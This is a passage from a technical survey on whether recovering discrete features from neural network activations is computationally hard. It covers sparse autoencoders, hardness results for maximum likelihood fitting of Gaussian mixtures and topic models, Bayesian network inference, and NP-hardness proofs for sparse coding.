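# The computational complexity of recovering discrete features from neural network activations

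## What recovering discrete features means and what makes a problem hard

On each input, each layer of a neural network produces a vector of m numbers, its *activation*. Interpretability researchers want to use that vector to identify properties of the input, called *features*, such as whether a text is in French or a photograph shows a dog. Single numbers in an activation seldom match single features, so researchers fit models that explain the whole vector through hidden variables, one per feature, often with just two values, on and off. Complexity theory studies how much computation problems require. Its theorems show that, for several of these fitting problems, no fast algorithm can solve every instance if a conjecture that most computer scientists believe is true. Whether these results limit what anyone can extract from a trained network depends a good deal on which problem each theorem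 covers.

### The linear feature model

The usual assumption is that every active feature adds its own fixed vector to the activation, whatever else is present:

x = Wz + noise

Here x is the activation and W is the *dictionary*, a matrix with m rows and d columns. Its column wⱼ is the *feature direction* of feature j. The *code* z has one entry per feature, recording whether that feature is active and how strongly. A *discrete* feature has finitely many possible values, such as 0 and 1 for an on/off feature. The number of features active at once is k, and a code is sparse when k is much smaller than d. The researcher's sample contains n activations.

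Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, introduced much of the vocabulary now used for this model. They cited word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as evidence that features act as directions. They were less sure how to define a feature. They considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a person can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They preferred the last but conceded that it is slightly circular. A complexity theorist can leave the definition open, because the mathematics only requires that some true W and z generated the data, but someone checking whether a method worked on a real network needs to know what counts as a feature.

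Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested the equation on images. They added a vision network's activations on a picture of a dog to its activations on a picture of a cat, then compared the sum with its activations on a picture of both animals. Over ten such examples, the match beat a baseline in the network's activations but not in the raw pixels. Ten examples are weak evidence for an equation that should hold across thousands of features, and adding two objects tells us little about whether an entry of z is binary or continuous. The on/off assumption is a simplification in any case. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), which works with binary features, lists among its limitations that continuous features, or discrete ones with more than two values, may be common in real networks. It also leaves open whether even a significant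 fraction of features are sparse.

If d is no larger than m and the directions are linearly independent, solving a system of linear equations recovers the code. Recovery is harder under *superposition*, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions then have to overlap, though a high-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that shows both the benefit and the limits of superposition. Put three directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart. To read the code, take the dot product of x with each direction and replace negative results with zero (ReLU). With only feature 1 on, the dot products are 1, −½ and −½, and the reading is exact. With features 1 and 2 on, they are ½, ½ and −1, so the reading picks out the right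 features at half strength. With all three on, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, the same as for an input with no features.

### Three tasks

"Recovering the features" can mean three different computations, and a theorem about one of them need not carry over to another.

*Inference* starts from a known dictionary and asks for the code of one activation. For on/off features:

minimise ‖x − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₀ over all z in {0,1}ᵈ

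The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second adds a penalty of λ for each active feature. Because every entry of z must be 0 or 1, one candidate can't be changed gradually into another. If the entries may instead be any real numbers, and the count is replaced by ‖z‖₁, the sum of their absolute values, the problem becomes convex. Every local minimum is then a global minimum, and standard algorithms can find it. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) used a convex problem of this general kind to encode new images with a dictionary learned from the 1.2 million images of the ImageNet training set. But the convex problem's solution agrees with the on/off solution only when W has suitable properties.

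Real-valued strengths don't remove the difficulty if the model keeps a separate on/off decision for each entry. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) puts a prior on each entry that combines a lump of probability at zero with a smooth spread above it. Finding the most probable code then takes a combinatorial search over which entries are nonzero, and the paper falls back on fixing the number of active entries in advance. (That a problem is a search in form does not prove that it has no shortcut. For that one needs a theorem.)

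*Dictionary learning* starts from n activations and looks for the dictionary and all n codes together:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − Wzᵢ‖² + λR(zᵢ) ) over W and z₁, …, zₙ

R is the sparsity penalty, for instance ‖z‖₀ or ‖z‖₁. With real-valued codes, one must also fix each column of W to unit length. Otherwise, doubling every direction and halving every code would halve the ‖z‖₁ penalty without changing the reconstruction. Because W and z are multiplied together, the problem is no longer convex, even with the ‖z‖₁ penalty. Algorithms commonly alternate between improving the codes with W fixed and improving W with the codes fixed. This lowers the loss at every step but can still end at a poor solution. The size of the problem is another difficulty. Elhage and colleagues guessed that a very large language model would require factoring a matrix of something like millions of neurons by billions of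 tokens, perhaps with a dictionary a thousand or more times larger than the layer.

The *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is the standard practical tool for this task. It is a network with one hidden layer, in two halves:

encoder: ẑ = ReLU(Ex + b)
decoder: x̂ = Ŵẑ + c

The matrix E and the vector b turn an activation into an estimated code. The matrix Ŵ and the vector c turn the code back into an estimated activation, and the columns of Ŵ are the estimated feature directions. Training adjusts all four by gradient descent to lower the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ẑ‖₁. Nobody knows d for a real layer, so the researcher chooses the number of hidden units. An SAE returns a strength of zero or more for each unit, even if the true feature is binary, because the formula doesn't restrict the code to two values.

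O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, separate the two jobs of an SAE. The decoder stores the dictionary, and the encoder infers the code for each activation. This inference is *amortised*, meaning that one trained function computes the codes of all activations, whereas classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for each one. The encoder may therefore miss the best code even when the dictionary is perfect, a shortfall they call the amortisation gap. Because the gap is a limit of a one-layer encoder, it does not settle whether a slower algorithm could find the best code.

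*Maximum likelihood* asks for more, namely a full probabilistic model of the activations. Suppose feature j is on with probability πⱼ, independently of the others, and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction. The task is then

maximise Σᵢ log Σ_z p(z) N(xᵢ; Wz, σ²I) over W, π and σ

where N(xᵢ; Wz, σ²I) is the density that the model gives to activation xᵢ if its code is z. The inner sum runs over every possible code. With d on/off features there are 2ᵈ of them, and for d = 1,000 that count has 302 digits. If exactly one feature may be on at a time, the sum shrinks to d terms and the model becomes a familiar one, a mixture of d spherical Gaussians: round clouds of points, each centred on a feature direction. *Universal NP-Hardness of Clustering under General Utilities* (2026) writes out the likelihood of that mixture as one of the clustering problems it treats. Clustering,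 in other words, is the special case k = 1 of feature extraction.

Bayes' rule links the SAE loss to the likelihood. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) treats the squared error as the negative log likelihood of an activation given its code, and the sparsity penalty as the negative log prior on the code. Minimising their sum gives the most probable code but not the maximum-likelihood dictionary, because the likelihood sums over all codes that could have produced an activation, while sparse coding keeps only the best one (*Representation Learning*, 2012). The two criteria should mostly agree when one code explains each activation far better than any other, but they can have different optimal dictionaries when several codes are close. *Representation Learning* adds that reading the penalty as a log prior is only one of the Bayesian interpretations compatible with the training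 criterion. A hardness theorem for maximum likelihood therefore doesn't by itself show that minimising the SAE loss is hard.

### What "hard" means

A computer can check a proposed code z in well under a millisecond by computing Wz and comparing it with x. Finding the code takes far longer if the only method is to try every possible set of active features. With 1,000 features and 5 active, there are about 8.25 trillion sets, and a machine that tested a billion sets a second would need about 2.3 hours for a single activation. With 10 active, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets, and the same machine would need roughly eight million years.

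Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Brute force is fast in this sense when k is fixed, because the number of sets to try grows like d to the power k, but even at k = 10 it is too slow to be practical. Theorems about sparse codes therefore let k grow with d. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve, and NP contains those for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed proof of "yes". A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most researchers think that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm that works on all inputs.

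To show that a problem is NP-hard, one uses a *reduction*, a fast procedure that rewrites any instance of a known NP-hard problem as an instance of the new one. Suppose a layer has one dimension, its features have directions 4, 11, 18, 29 and 37, and its activation is 51. The features that are on are those with directions 4, 18 and 29, because these add up to 51. Finding them means solving a subset-sum problem, in which one chooses numbers from a list that add up to a target. Every subset-sum problem can be rewritten as an inference problem in this way, so a fast algorithm for all inference problems would also solve all subset-sum problems quickly. Subset sum has been known to be NP-hard since the 1970s, so inference is NP-hard too. Rewriting inference as a hard problem instead would not show that inference is hard, because easy problems can also be rewritten as instances of hard ones.

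NP-hardness is *worst-case* hardness. It rules out an algorithm that is both fast and correct on every input, but not one that is fast and correct on nearly all inputs that arise in practice. In the subset-sum example, when the numbers are small, a program can solve the puzzle quickly by keeping a table of every total it can reach. The hard cases need numbers with more digits than a 16-bit activation entry can hold. With many dimensions, however, hard cases exist even when every entry of W is 0 or 1, so low precision alone doesn't make the problem easy.

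A researcher extracting features would be content with a nearly optimal answer, so results on *hardness of approximation* are more informative. These results use a reduction that turns "yes" instances of a known NP-hard problem into instances with a low best loss, and "no" instances into instances whose best loss is, for example, at least twice as high. An algorithm guaranteed to come within a factor smaller than two of the best loss would then solve the known problem, so coming that close is also NP-hard. These theorems usually concern the value of the loss and don't directly address how many features an algorithm gets right.

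*Average-case* hardness concerns typical inputs drawn from a stated distribution. The natural setting is a *planted model*, in which a true W and true codes are chosen at random and used to generate the activations, and the algorithm has to recover them. In Gaussian mixtures, the difficulty can depend heavily on the distribution. *Learning mixtures of spherical Gaussians* (2012) gives an efficient method for spherical clouds whose centres are in general position. It estimates the low-order moments (simple averages of products of coordinates) and computes the centres from them, without searching over assignments of points to clouds. This is consistent with worst-case hardness, because a worst-case algorithm has to fit any set of points, including points that never came from a mixture. Clouds stretched in arbitrary directions can be harder to cluster. *Dimension Reduction via Sum-of-Squares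 and Improved Clustering Algorithms for Non-Spherical Mixtures* (2024) reports connections between the hardness of clustering them and lattice problems central to modern cryptography. One hard family hides a one-dimensional pattern along a random direction and has plain Gaussian noise in all the others, though some of its clouds have exponentially small weight. Evidence of this kind rests on stronger conjectures than P ≠ NP, because a typical reduction from an NP-hard problem produces contrived instances, and their hardness doesn't imply that random instances are hard.

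A method getting stuck is not evidence that a problem is hard in any of these senses. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that SAE-type losses have spurious local minima, in which one hidden unit responds to two features while another never fires. Gradient descent can stop there. Under the paper's assumptions, anyone who knows W can write down a much better solution by setting the encoder matrix to the transpose of W and the decoder matrix to W. A better starting point or a different algorithm might reach that solution.

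### Missing information

All of this supposes that the data determine the answer. Sometimes they don't, and then the speed of the computer is beside the point.

Three features in two dimensions might have directions (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The activation is then (1,1) both when features 1 and 2 are on and when only feature 3 is on. There are only eight possible codes, but no algorithm can tell from the activation which case occurred. In a layer with 50 dimensions, 1,000 random directions, five active features and no noise, every set of five gives a different activation (with probability one), and naming a set takes only about 43 bits. The activation therefore contains enough information to identify the active features, and the open question is how long that takes.

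A further assumption about how the data arose can break the tie, but it may be false. If we assume sparsity, we choose feature 3, since one active feature is fewer than two. When each feature is active independently in one input out of a hundred, the odds are 99 to 1 that this choice is correct. But if feature 3 is active in only one input out of a million, while the other two keep their rate of one in a hundred, the pair is about 100 times more likely than feature 3 alone, and the sparser code is almost always wrong.

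The same problem arises for the dictionary. A model is *identifiable* if unlimited data and computation would determine the true W, apart from harmless changes such as renumbering the features or rescaling a direction along with its code. In the example above, suppose a researcher doesn't know the dictionary and sees only the points (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Two features explain them perfectly, and so do three, so zero reconstruction error can't determine which dictionary is the true one. More data of the same kind won't help unless the frequencies of the points carry information that the model can use. On/off codes remove one ambiguity, since fixing "on" at 1 also fixes the length of each direction. If the model has a constant offset, as the SAE decoder does, they add another, because reversing a direction and adjusting the offset swaps the meanings of on and off. Sparsity is normally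 needed to decide which state counts as "on". Because someone who can read codes through a known W may have no guarantee of identifying an unknown W, Shi and colleagues treat the two problems separately.

### Three positions

There are three positions one can take on what the hardness theorems mean for trained networks.

- The theorems mark a real limit: no fast method fits these models or infers their codes in general, so researchers should expect features that no affordable method recovers.
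- Structure in the data removes the limit: real activations are sparse, or have well-spread directions, or vary in ways that rule out the contrived hard cases, and fast algorithms succeed on them.
- The fitting objective fails before computing power matters: the dictionary with the best score need not hold the network's features, so even a perfect optimiser would return the wrong ones.

Klindt and colleagues contribute to the second by arguing that compressed sensing (the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements) guarantees recovery under stated conditions. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) provide a premise for the third in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, where they note that at a fixed level of sparsity, the dictionary that reconstructs best can have directions that each mix several features. They respond by adding a better prior to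 the objective, which suggests they don't think fitting is hopeless.

How much the hardness theorems matter in practice depends on whether activations resemble the hard instances or typical draws from a more benign distribution, and on whether typical draws are also hard. It may also matter that the network's later layers have to use these features with operations that take little compute. The objection to the objective is that the dictionary with the lowest loss may not be the one the network uses, and a faster algorithm would not change that.

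## The argument for a limit from maximum likelihood and inference

Fitting even a single on/off feature by maximum likelihood is NP-hard. If activations have the form x = b + wz + noise, where b is a constant offset, w is the feature's direction, z is 0 or 1, and the noise is spherical Gaussian, then they follow a mixture of two spherical Gaussians, centred on b and b + w. Tosh and Dasgupta (2018) proved in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians is NP-hard* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can fit such a mixture near-optimally to every set of points. The hard cases involve no superposition and no large dictionary, so the theorem is a natural starting point for arguing that complexity theory limits feature extraction.

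### From k-means to likelihood

The proof goes through *k-means*, an older clustering problem. In Tosh and Dasgupta's formulas, k counts the components of the mixture and d is the dimension of the data (m in the linear feature model). Given n points, k-means looks for the k centres that minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre:

Φ(μ) = Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²

A mixture whose components share one variance σ² has the log-likelihood

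LL(π, μ, σ) = Σᵢ ln Σⱼ πⱼ N(xᵢ; μⱼ, σ²)

where πⱼ is the share of component j. K-means assigns each point to one centre, while the likelihood spreads each point over all the components. Aloise and colleagues had proved in 2009 that k-means is NP-hard with only two centres, even when every coordinate is −1, 0 or 1. What remained was to show that anyone who could maximise the likelihood could also solve k-means.

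Two bounds do this. The inner sum has k terms, so it is at most k times its largest term. Adding up over the points, and dropping ln πⱼ because it is never positive, gives

LL ≤ n ln k + (nd/2) ln(1/2πσ²) − Φ(μ)/2σ²

(the π inside the logarithm is the number 3.14…). The right-hand side is largest when σ² = Φ(μ)/nd, and so

LL ≤ n ln k + (nd/2) ln(nd/2πΦ(μ)) − nd/2

For the other bound, take the best k-means centres, give each component the share 1/k, and set the variance to Φ_OPT/nd, where Φ_OPT is the lowest possible k-means cost. The inner sum is at least as large as its term for the nearest centre, so the log-likelihood of this mixture is at least

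−n ln k + (nd/2) ln(nd/2πΦ_OPT) − nd/2

The best mixture can't do worse. Subtracting one bound from the other and multiplying by 2/nd gives the inequality on which the paper rests:

ln(Φ(μ)/Φ_OPT) ≤ 4 ln k/d + (2/nd)(LL_OPT − LL)

If a mixture's likelihood is close to the best possible, the k-means cost of its centres is also close to the best possible, apart from the term 4 ln k/d. This term arises because k-means assigns each point to a single centre, while a mixture spreads each point over the centres.

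Suppose a mixture with two components is fitted to n = 100 points in d = 10 dimensions, and its log-likelihood is 1 below the best. The two terms are 0.277 and 0.002, so the k-means cost could be 32% above the optimum, which is too loose to be useful. Tosh and Dasgupta therefore pad every point with extra coordinates equal to zero. This leaves the distances between points, and so the k-means problem, unchanged, but with d = 1,000 the terms fall to 0.0028 and 0.00002, and the cost is within about 0.3% of the optimum. Padding works because the best-fitting variance is the k-means cost divided by nd. The extra coordinates increase d without changing the cost, so the variance shrinks, the components become narrower, and each point ends up belonging almost entirely to one component.

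Aloise and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard even to come within a factor of 1 + 1/β(n) of the best two-centre cost, where β is a low-order polynomial. Tosh and Dasgupta pad the points to more than 16β(n) ln k dimensions and require a log-likelihood within 1 of the best. By the inequality, the cost of the resulting centres is then within that factor of the best. Padding increases the size of the input only polynomially, so the conversion takes polynomial time.

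The two-centre problem is hard only when the number of dimensions can grow. In a fixed number of dimensions it is easy, because a flat boundary separates the two best clusters and n points allow only polynomially many such divisions. With many centres, however, k-means is NP-hard even for points in a plane, as *Universal NP-Hardness of Clustering under General Utilities* notes.

If each component can have its own variance, the likelihood has no maximum. It grows without bound as the variance of a component centred on a single data point shrinks to zero. Tosh and Dasgupta therefore impose a minimum variance. They prove that this version is also NP-hard with two components, using more padding to force the variances close to the minimum.

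The padded points could not have come from the model that the algorithm must fit to them. Spherical noise disturbs every coordinate, so a mixture with any noise at all has probability zero of producing a coordinate that is exactly zero in every point. (This is a fact about the proof. It doesn't show that unpadded instances are easy.)

### How close to the optimum

Getting within 1 of the best log-likelihood is a demanding standard. With 100 points in 1,000 dimensions, the log-likelihood sums over 100,000 coordinates, so a gap of 1 averages a hundred-thousandth per coordinate. Most researchers would settle for much less, and with two components a coarser answer may well take little computation. Blömer, Brauer and Bujna (2018), in *Hard-Clustering with Gaussian Mixture Models*, studied a related likelihood in which each point belongs to exactly one component. Their algorithm returns, with any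 desired probability, a mixture whose negative log-likelihood is at most 1 + ε times that of the best solution. Its running time is linear in the number of points and in the dimension, apart from some very slowly growing factors, and exponential only in roughly the number of components divided by ε. The guarantee holds only if the points are at least a minimum distance apart and each cluster has at least two points. The exponential factor also makes the algorithm unusable with thousands of components.

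Tosh and Dasgupta also rule out coarser approximations when there are many components. They describe a family of point sets, with k growing in proportion to n, on which it is NP-hard to come within c₀dn of the best log-likelihood, for some constant c₀. The log-likelihoods of all reasonable mixtures for these points lie in a range whose width is also proportional to dn, so fast algorithms can't guarantee getting closer to the best than some fixed fraction of that range. The proof uses a 2015 result by Awasthi and colleagues that coming within some constant factor c of the best k-means cost is NP-hard, even for points with coordinates 0 or 1 and at most two ones each. It allows any c₀ below (ln c)/2. If c were 1.01, c₀ would be just under 0.005, so the theorem could rule out only quite accurate approximations.

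A ratio of one component for every few data points may not be far from what occurs in interpretability. Elhage and colleagues' guess about a very large language model implies about as many features as tokens, with billions of each. But researchers can always record more tokens, and the theorem doesn't cover the case where the data keeps growing while the dictionary stays the same size.

*Universal NP-Hardness of Clustering under General Utilities* makes a much broader claim. It defines clustering as dividing the data into k groups to maximise a score, which may be any quantity that can be computed quickly from the division and the distances, and concludes that every sufficiently expressive score makes the problem intractable. However, the proof covers only two scores, and the definition also admits scores that are trivial to maximise, such as a constant. The first score in the proof encodes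 graph colouring. Adjacent vertices become points at distance 1, all other pairs get distance 2, and the score penalises each pair at distance 1 that shares a group. Maximising this score keeps near points apart, which is the opposite of what people usually want from clustering. The second score is the k-median cost, which was already known to be hard to optimise. For Gaussian mixtures the paper relies on Tosh and Dasgupta's theorem, so it gives no additional reason to think fitting features is hard.

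### Topic models, and data that no model generated

In a mixture, each point comes from one component. A *topic model* treats a document as a blend of topics, each a probability distribution over words, so it is closer to an activation with several active features. *Learning Topic Models* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2012) proved that maximum likelihood is also NP-hard for topic models, even with only two topics.

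The proof starts from minimum bisection, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two equal halves with as few edges as possible between them. Each vertex becomes a word, and each edge becomes a two-word document containing its endpoints. For every word, the proof then adds a huge number of documents that contain only that word, twice. These repeated-word documents force the best fit to place nearly all of each word's weight in one topic and to weight all words almost equally, so the two topics correspond to two halves of the graph. With n words, an edge document has probability 4/(3n²) if its words share a topic and 2/(3n²) if they don't. Each edge between the halves therefore lowers the log-likelihood by ln 2, or about 0.69, so the most likely topics give the minimum bisection.

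For a graph with 100 vertices and 300 edges, the construction requires about 25 billion repeated-word documents for each word, or 2.5 trillion in all. Another 300 documents encode the graph problem. To solve it, an algorithm must compute the log-likelihood of the entire collection with an error smaller than 0.69, a difference too small to notice when fitting topics to newspapers.

Finding the maximum-likelihood topics remains hard even if every topic must have an anchor word, one that occurs in that topic and in no other. Yet Arora and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that estimates such topics, to any chosen accuracy, from documents generated by a topic model of this kind. Both theorems assume anchor words, but the hardness theorem is about maximizing the likelihood of an arbitrary collection of documents, while the algorithm has to approximate the true topics that generated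 its documents.

Tosh and Dasgupta draw the same contrast about their own result. They cite earlier work on efficiently recovering a mixture, under certain conditions, from data that the mixture generated.

Someone who believes in a real limit can reply that no trained network draws its activations from a Gaussian mixture or a topic model. Guarantees for generated data require the model to be right, or nearly right in some stated sense, and activations may well violate that requirement. As far as the theory goes, activations then belong with arbitrary data, for which no fast method has a guarantee. This seems to be the best version of the argument, and it is a good reason not to expect guarantees, but a weaker reason to expect failure. The theorems show that there are datasets on which every fast algorithm fails, and the datasets in the proofs encode combinatorial problems. Those datasets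 also have no true dictionary behind them, so an algorithm that falls short of the best likelihood on them hasn't missed any real feature, only a better fit.

### Inference in Bayesian networks

The subset-sum example showed that finding the exact code of an activation is NP-hard even when the dictionary is known. Often, however, a researcher wants the probability that a certain feature is on, averaged over all the codes that could have produced the activation. Standard maximum-likelihood algorithms compute such probabilities repeatedly during training, so the time this takes matters for fitting as well.

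The general setting is a *Bayesian network*, a set of random variables joined by arrows, in which the distribution of each variable depends only on the variables with arrows into it. The linear feature model is a simple case, with arrows from the d features to the m coordinates of the activation. *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* (Cooper, 1990) showed that computing probabilities exactly in such networks is NP-hard. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that this is because a network can encode satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false makes a logical formula hold. Each variable of the formula becomes a fair coin, and an output variable is true exactly when the formula holds. With 20 coins, the probability that the output is true is about one in a million if a single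 assignment satisfies the formula, and zero if none does. An estimate within any constant factor of the true probability would distinguish these cases, so this kind of approximation is hard too.

A small absolute error is a weaker demand, since an estimate that meets it can't separate one in a million from zero. Dagum and Luby (1993), in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard*, proved that meeting it is still NP-hard. According to the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference*, this holds for any guaranteed error below 0.5. Always answering 0.5 keeps the error at or below 0.5, so it is NP-hard to guarantee an improvement on this answer by a fixed margin on every network.

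Even a rough estimate of a conditional probability can reveal whether a formula is satisfiable. We can show this by adding a switch and ten idle coins to the network. The output is true if the switch is on and the formula holds, or if the switch is off and every coin, including the idle ones, shows heads. Suppose we observe that the output is true. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the probability that the switch is on is 0. If exactly one does, that probability is 1,024/1,025, because there are 1,024 ways for the switch to be on (one for each outcome of the idle coins) and one way for it to be off. According to Huggins, randomness doesn't help either, because a fast randomised algorithm that approximates such probabilities with high probability would imply fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP.

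These theorems cover Bayesian networks in general, so they need not apply to the two-layer, additive networks that describe activations. For those, hardness follows from subset sum, at least when there is very little noise. Suppose a method could estimate, to within 0.49, the probability that each feature is on. One could then decide the features one at a time, switching a feature on and subtracting its direction from the activation if its estimate is at least one half, then running the method again on what is left. If the noise is low enough and each feature is on half the time, almost all the probability lies on codes that reproduce the activation exactly, so this procedure finds such a code whenever one exists. Finding such a code solves subset sum, so estimating the probabilities is NP-hard in the linear feature model too.

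Networks without extreme probabilities are an exception. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, traced the hardness to conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. The probability of each value of a variable depends on the variables with arrows into it. If the ratio between the highest and lowest levels of that probability grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the network, for every variable and value, their randomised algorithm approximates the probabilities in polynomial time. Activations with little noise don't meet this condition. If the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and two codes predict values for a coordinate that differ by 1, observing exactly the first predicted value is e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times more likely under the first code than under the second. The exception also doesn't cover the search for the single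 most probable assignment. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi, in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities*, showed that finding or approximating this assignment remains NP-hard when the probabilities stay away from zero.

### Inference with few active topics

The best-known topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), shows more precisely where inference turns from easy to hard. Each document's proportions of T topics are drawn from a prior with parameter α. A small α makes it more likely that a few topics dominate a document. Each of the document's N words then comes from one topic, picked according to those proportions. In *Complexity of Inference in Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, Sontag and Roy took the topics as known and studied two inference tasks.

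In the first, one looks for the most probable assignment of topics to words. If nₜ words go to topic t, the quantity to maximise is

Σₜ ln Γ(nₜ + α) + Σᵢ ln Pr(word i | its topic)

where Γ is the gamma function, a smooth version of the factorial. The first sum is higher when the words concentrate in few topics. Suppose a document has six words, numbered 1 to 6, and there are three topics, each uniform over three words: {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {2,3,4}. With α = 1 the first sum is the logarithm of the product of the factorials nₜ!. Using the first two topics gives 3! × 3! = 36. Starting with {2,3,4} instead leaves word 1 for one topic and words 5 and 6 for another, which gives 3! × 1! × 2! = 12 and an assignment that is only a third as probable. With six words anyone can spot the better choice. In general, finding it amounts to packing as many non-overlapping sets as possible into a collection,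 and Sontag and Roy used this to prove that the task is NP-hard for every α above zero.

The task can be solved in polynomial time if the best assignment uses at most τ topics and τ is a constant. The algorithm tries every choice of τ topics and every way of dividing the word count among them, and each time uses a standard matching algorithm to place the words. Its running time is on the order of (NT)^τ (N + τ)³. Sontag and Roy believe that many real applications have few topics per document. But with N = 100 words, T = 200 topics and τ = 5, the formula gives about 4 × 10²⁷ steps, so this algorithm would be impractical.

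The second task is to find the most probable topic proportions for the document, without assigning individual words to topics. If α is at least 1, standard methods solve it quickly, because every local maximum of the function being maximised is a global maximum. If α is below 1, the task is NP-hard in general. Real models tend to have α below 1. When Sontag and Roy fitted 200 topics to abstracts from a machine-learning conference, they found values from 0.0009 to 0.135, with a median of 0.01. When α is below 1, the density is infinite wherever a proportion is zero, so one has to set a minimum proportion, and the hardness proof applies only when this minimum is exponentially small. The prior then favours unused topics so strongly that the best solution uses the fewest topics that can account for every word. Finding that number is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard.

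Sparsity makes the first task easier because a document with few topics leaves fewer combinations to try. It makes the second harder because sparsity is part of the score, so the algorithm has to find the sparsest explanation, however many topics that takes. An SAE-style penalty on active features also makes sparsity part of the score. The length of the search then depends on how many features produced the activation, and the penalty can't guarantee that this number is small. Sontag and Roy leave open whether natural documents have a structure that separates them from the hard instances in their proofs.

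## The argument for a limit from sparse coding and dictionary learning

Interpretability researchers usually fit the linear feature model, x = Wz, which is related to Gaussian mixtures and topic models but has its own hardness theorems. Some apply to inferring z when the dictionary W is known, and others to finding W when it is unknown. Several have short proofs, which make it fairly easy to see what a hard instance looks like.

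### From one dimension to many

When features are either on or off and the activation has one dimension, inference is again the subset-sum problem. Suppose the directions are 3, 34, 4, 12, 5 and 2, and the activation is 9. Two codes reproduce it exactly. One turns on the features with directions 4 and 5, and the other turns on those with directions 3, 4 and 2. A penalty on the number of active features is lower for the first code, which uses two features instead of three.

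With numbers this small, a program can avoid trying all 64 codes by going through the directions one by one and keeping a table of every total up to 9 that it can reach, along with the fewest features needed for each. The 3 and the 4 give the totals 3, 4 and 7 (34 and 12 are too large). The 5 adds 5, 8 and 9, with two features needed to reach 9. Adding the 2 to 7 also gives 9, but that takes three features, so the entry for 9 doesn't change. This technique is called dynamic programming, and Bellman's version for subset sum dates from 1957. For 1,000 features and an activation of one million, it takes about a billion steps, while brute force would have to try 2¹⁰⁰⁰ codes. It is still not a polynomial-time algorithm, because every extra digit in the activation makes the table ten times longer.

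In several dimensions, the table needs an entry for every vector that a sum can reach. If each coordinate can take any whole value from 0 to 100, the table needs 101 entries in one dimension, about 10,000 in two and about 10¹⁰⁰ in fifty. Chen, Mao and Zhang (2026), in *Subset Sum and Integer Programming Feasibility Test in Near-Optimal Time*, reduced the running time to roughly Nᵐ for directions with whole-number entries between −N and N, when the number of dimensions m is fixed. This is still 10⁵⁰ steps for N = 10 and m = 50. The exponent probably can't be much smaller. *Tight (S)ETH-based Lower Bounds for Pseudopolynomial Algorithms for Bin Packing* (2026) assumes a standard conjecture, roughly that no algorithm for logical satisfiability is much faster than trying every assignment. It proves that an algorithm for m-dimensional subset sum must either take time exponential in the number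 of features or have a running time that grows essentially like Tᵐ, where T is the sum of the target's coordinates.

Low precision doesn't rule out hard instances in a layer with thousands of dimensions, because extra dimensions can replace extra digits. *An Algorithmic Theory of Integer Programming* (2019) converts a one-dimensional problem with large numbers into a many-dimensional problem with small ones by giving each digit its own coordinate and adding items that handle carrying. Numbers with 90 decimal digits become vectors with 90 coordinates, none larger than 10.

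### The sparsest code

In most sparse coding, the active entries of z can be any real numbers, and the goal is to have as few of them as possible. *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems* (Natarajan, 1995) proved that finding the sparsest code is also NP-hard, even if the code only has to reconstruct x to within a given error tolerance.

Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues give a version of the construction in *NP-hardness of ℓ₀ minimization problems*, starting from the exact cover problem. The problem is to choose triples from a given list so that each of m items appears in exactly one chosen triple. Each item becomes a coordinate, and each triple becomes a feature direction with a 1 in the coordinates of its three items and 0 elsewhere. The activation has a 1 in every coordinate. With six items and the triples {1,2,4}, {3,5,6}, {1,3,5} and {2,5,6}, the sparsest code uses only the first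 two features.

A code with j nonzero entries can affect at most 3j coordinates, so at least m/3 features must be active. Exactly m/3 are enough only if their triples don't overlap, and then each must have strength 1. A code this sparse is therefore binary even though the problem doesn't require it, so the same proof works when codes must be non-negative, as in an SAE, or binary. *An SDP Relaxation for the Sparse Integer Least Squares Problem* (2022) uses exact cover in the same way for codes with integer entries.

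The construction also covers the penalised objective ‖x − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₀ if λ is between 0 and 3. Using q fewer features than an exact cover lowers the penalty by λq but leaves at least 3q coordinates at zero, each of which adds 1 to the squared error. Nguyen and colleagues wrote this proof after finding gaps in earlier ones. They leave the case λ ≥ 3 open, though rescaling seems to settle it, because multiplying x and W by 10 has the same effect on the best code as dividing λ by 100.

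Near-optimal codes are a more realistic goal. Natarajan proved a guarantee for the greedy heuristic, which builds up a code by adding one feature at a time. The number of features it uses is at most

18 · Opt(ε/2) · ‖W⁺‖² · ln(‖x‖/ε)

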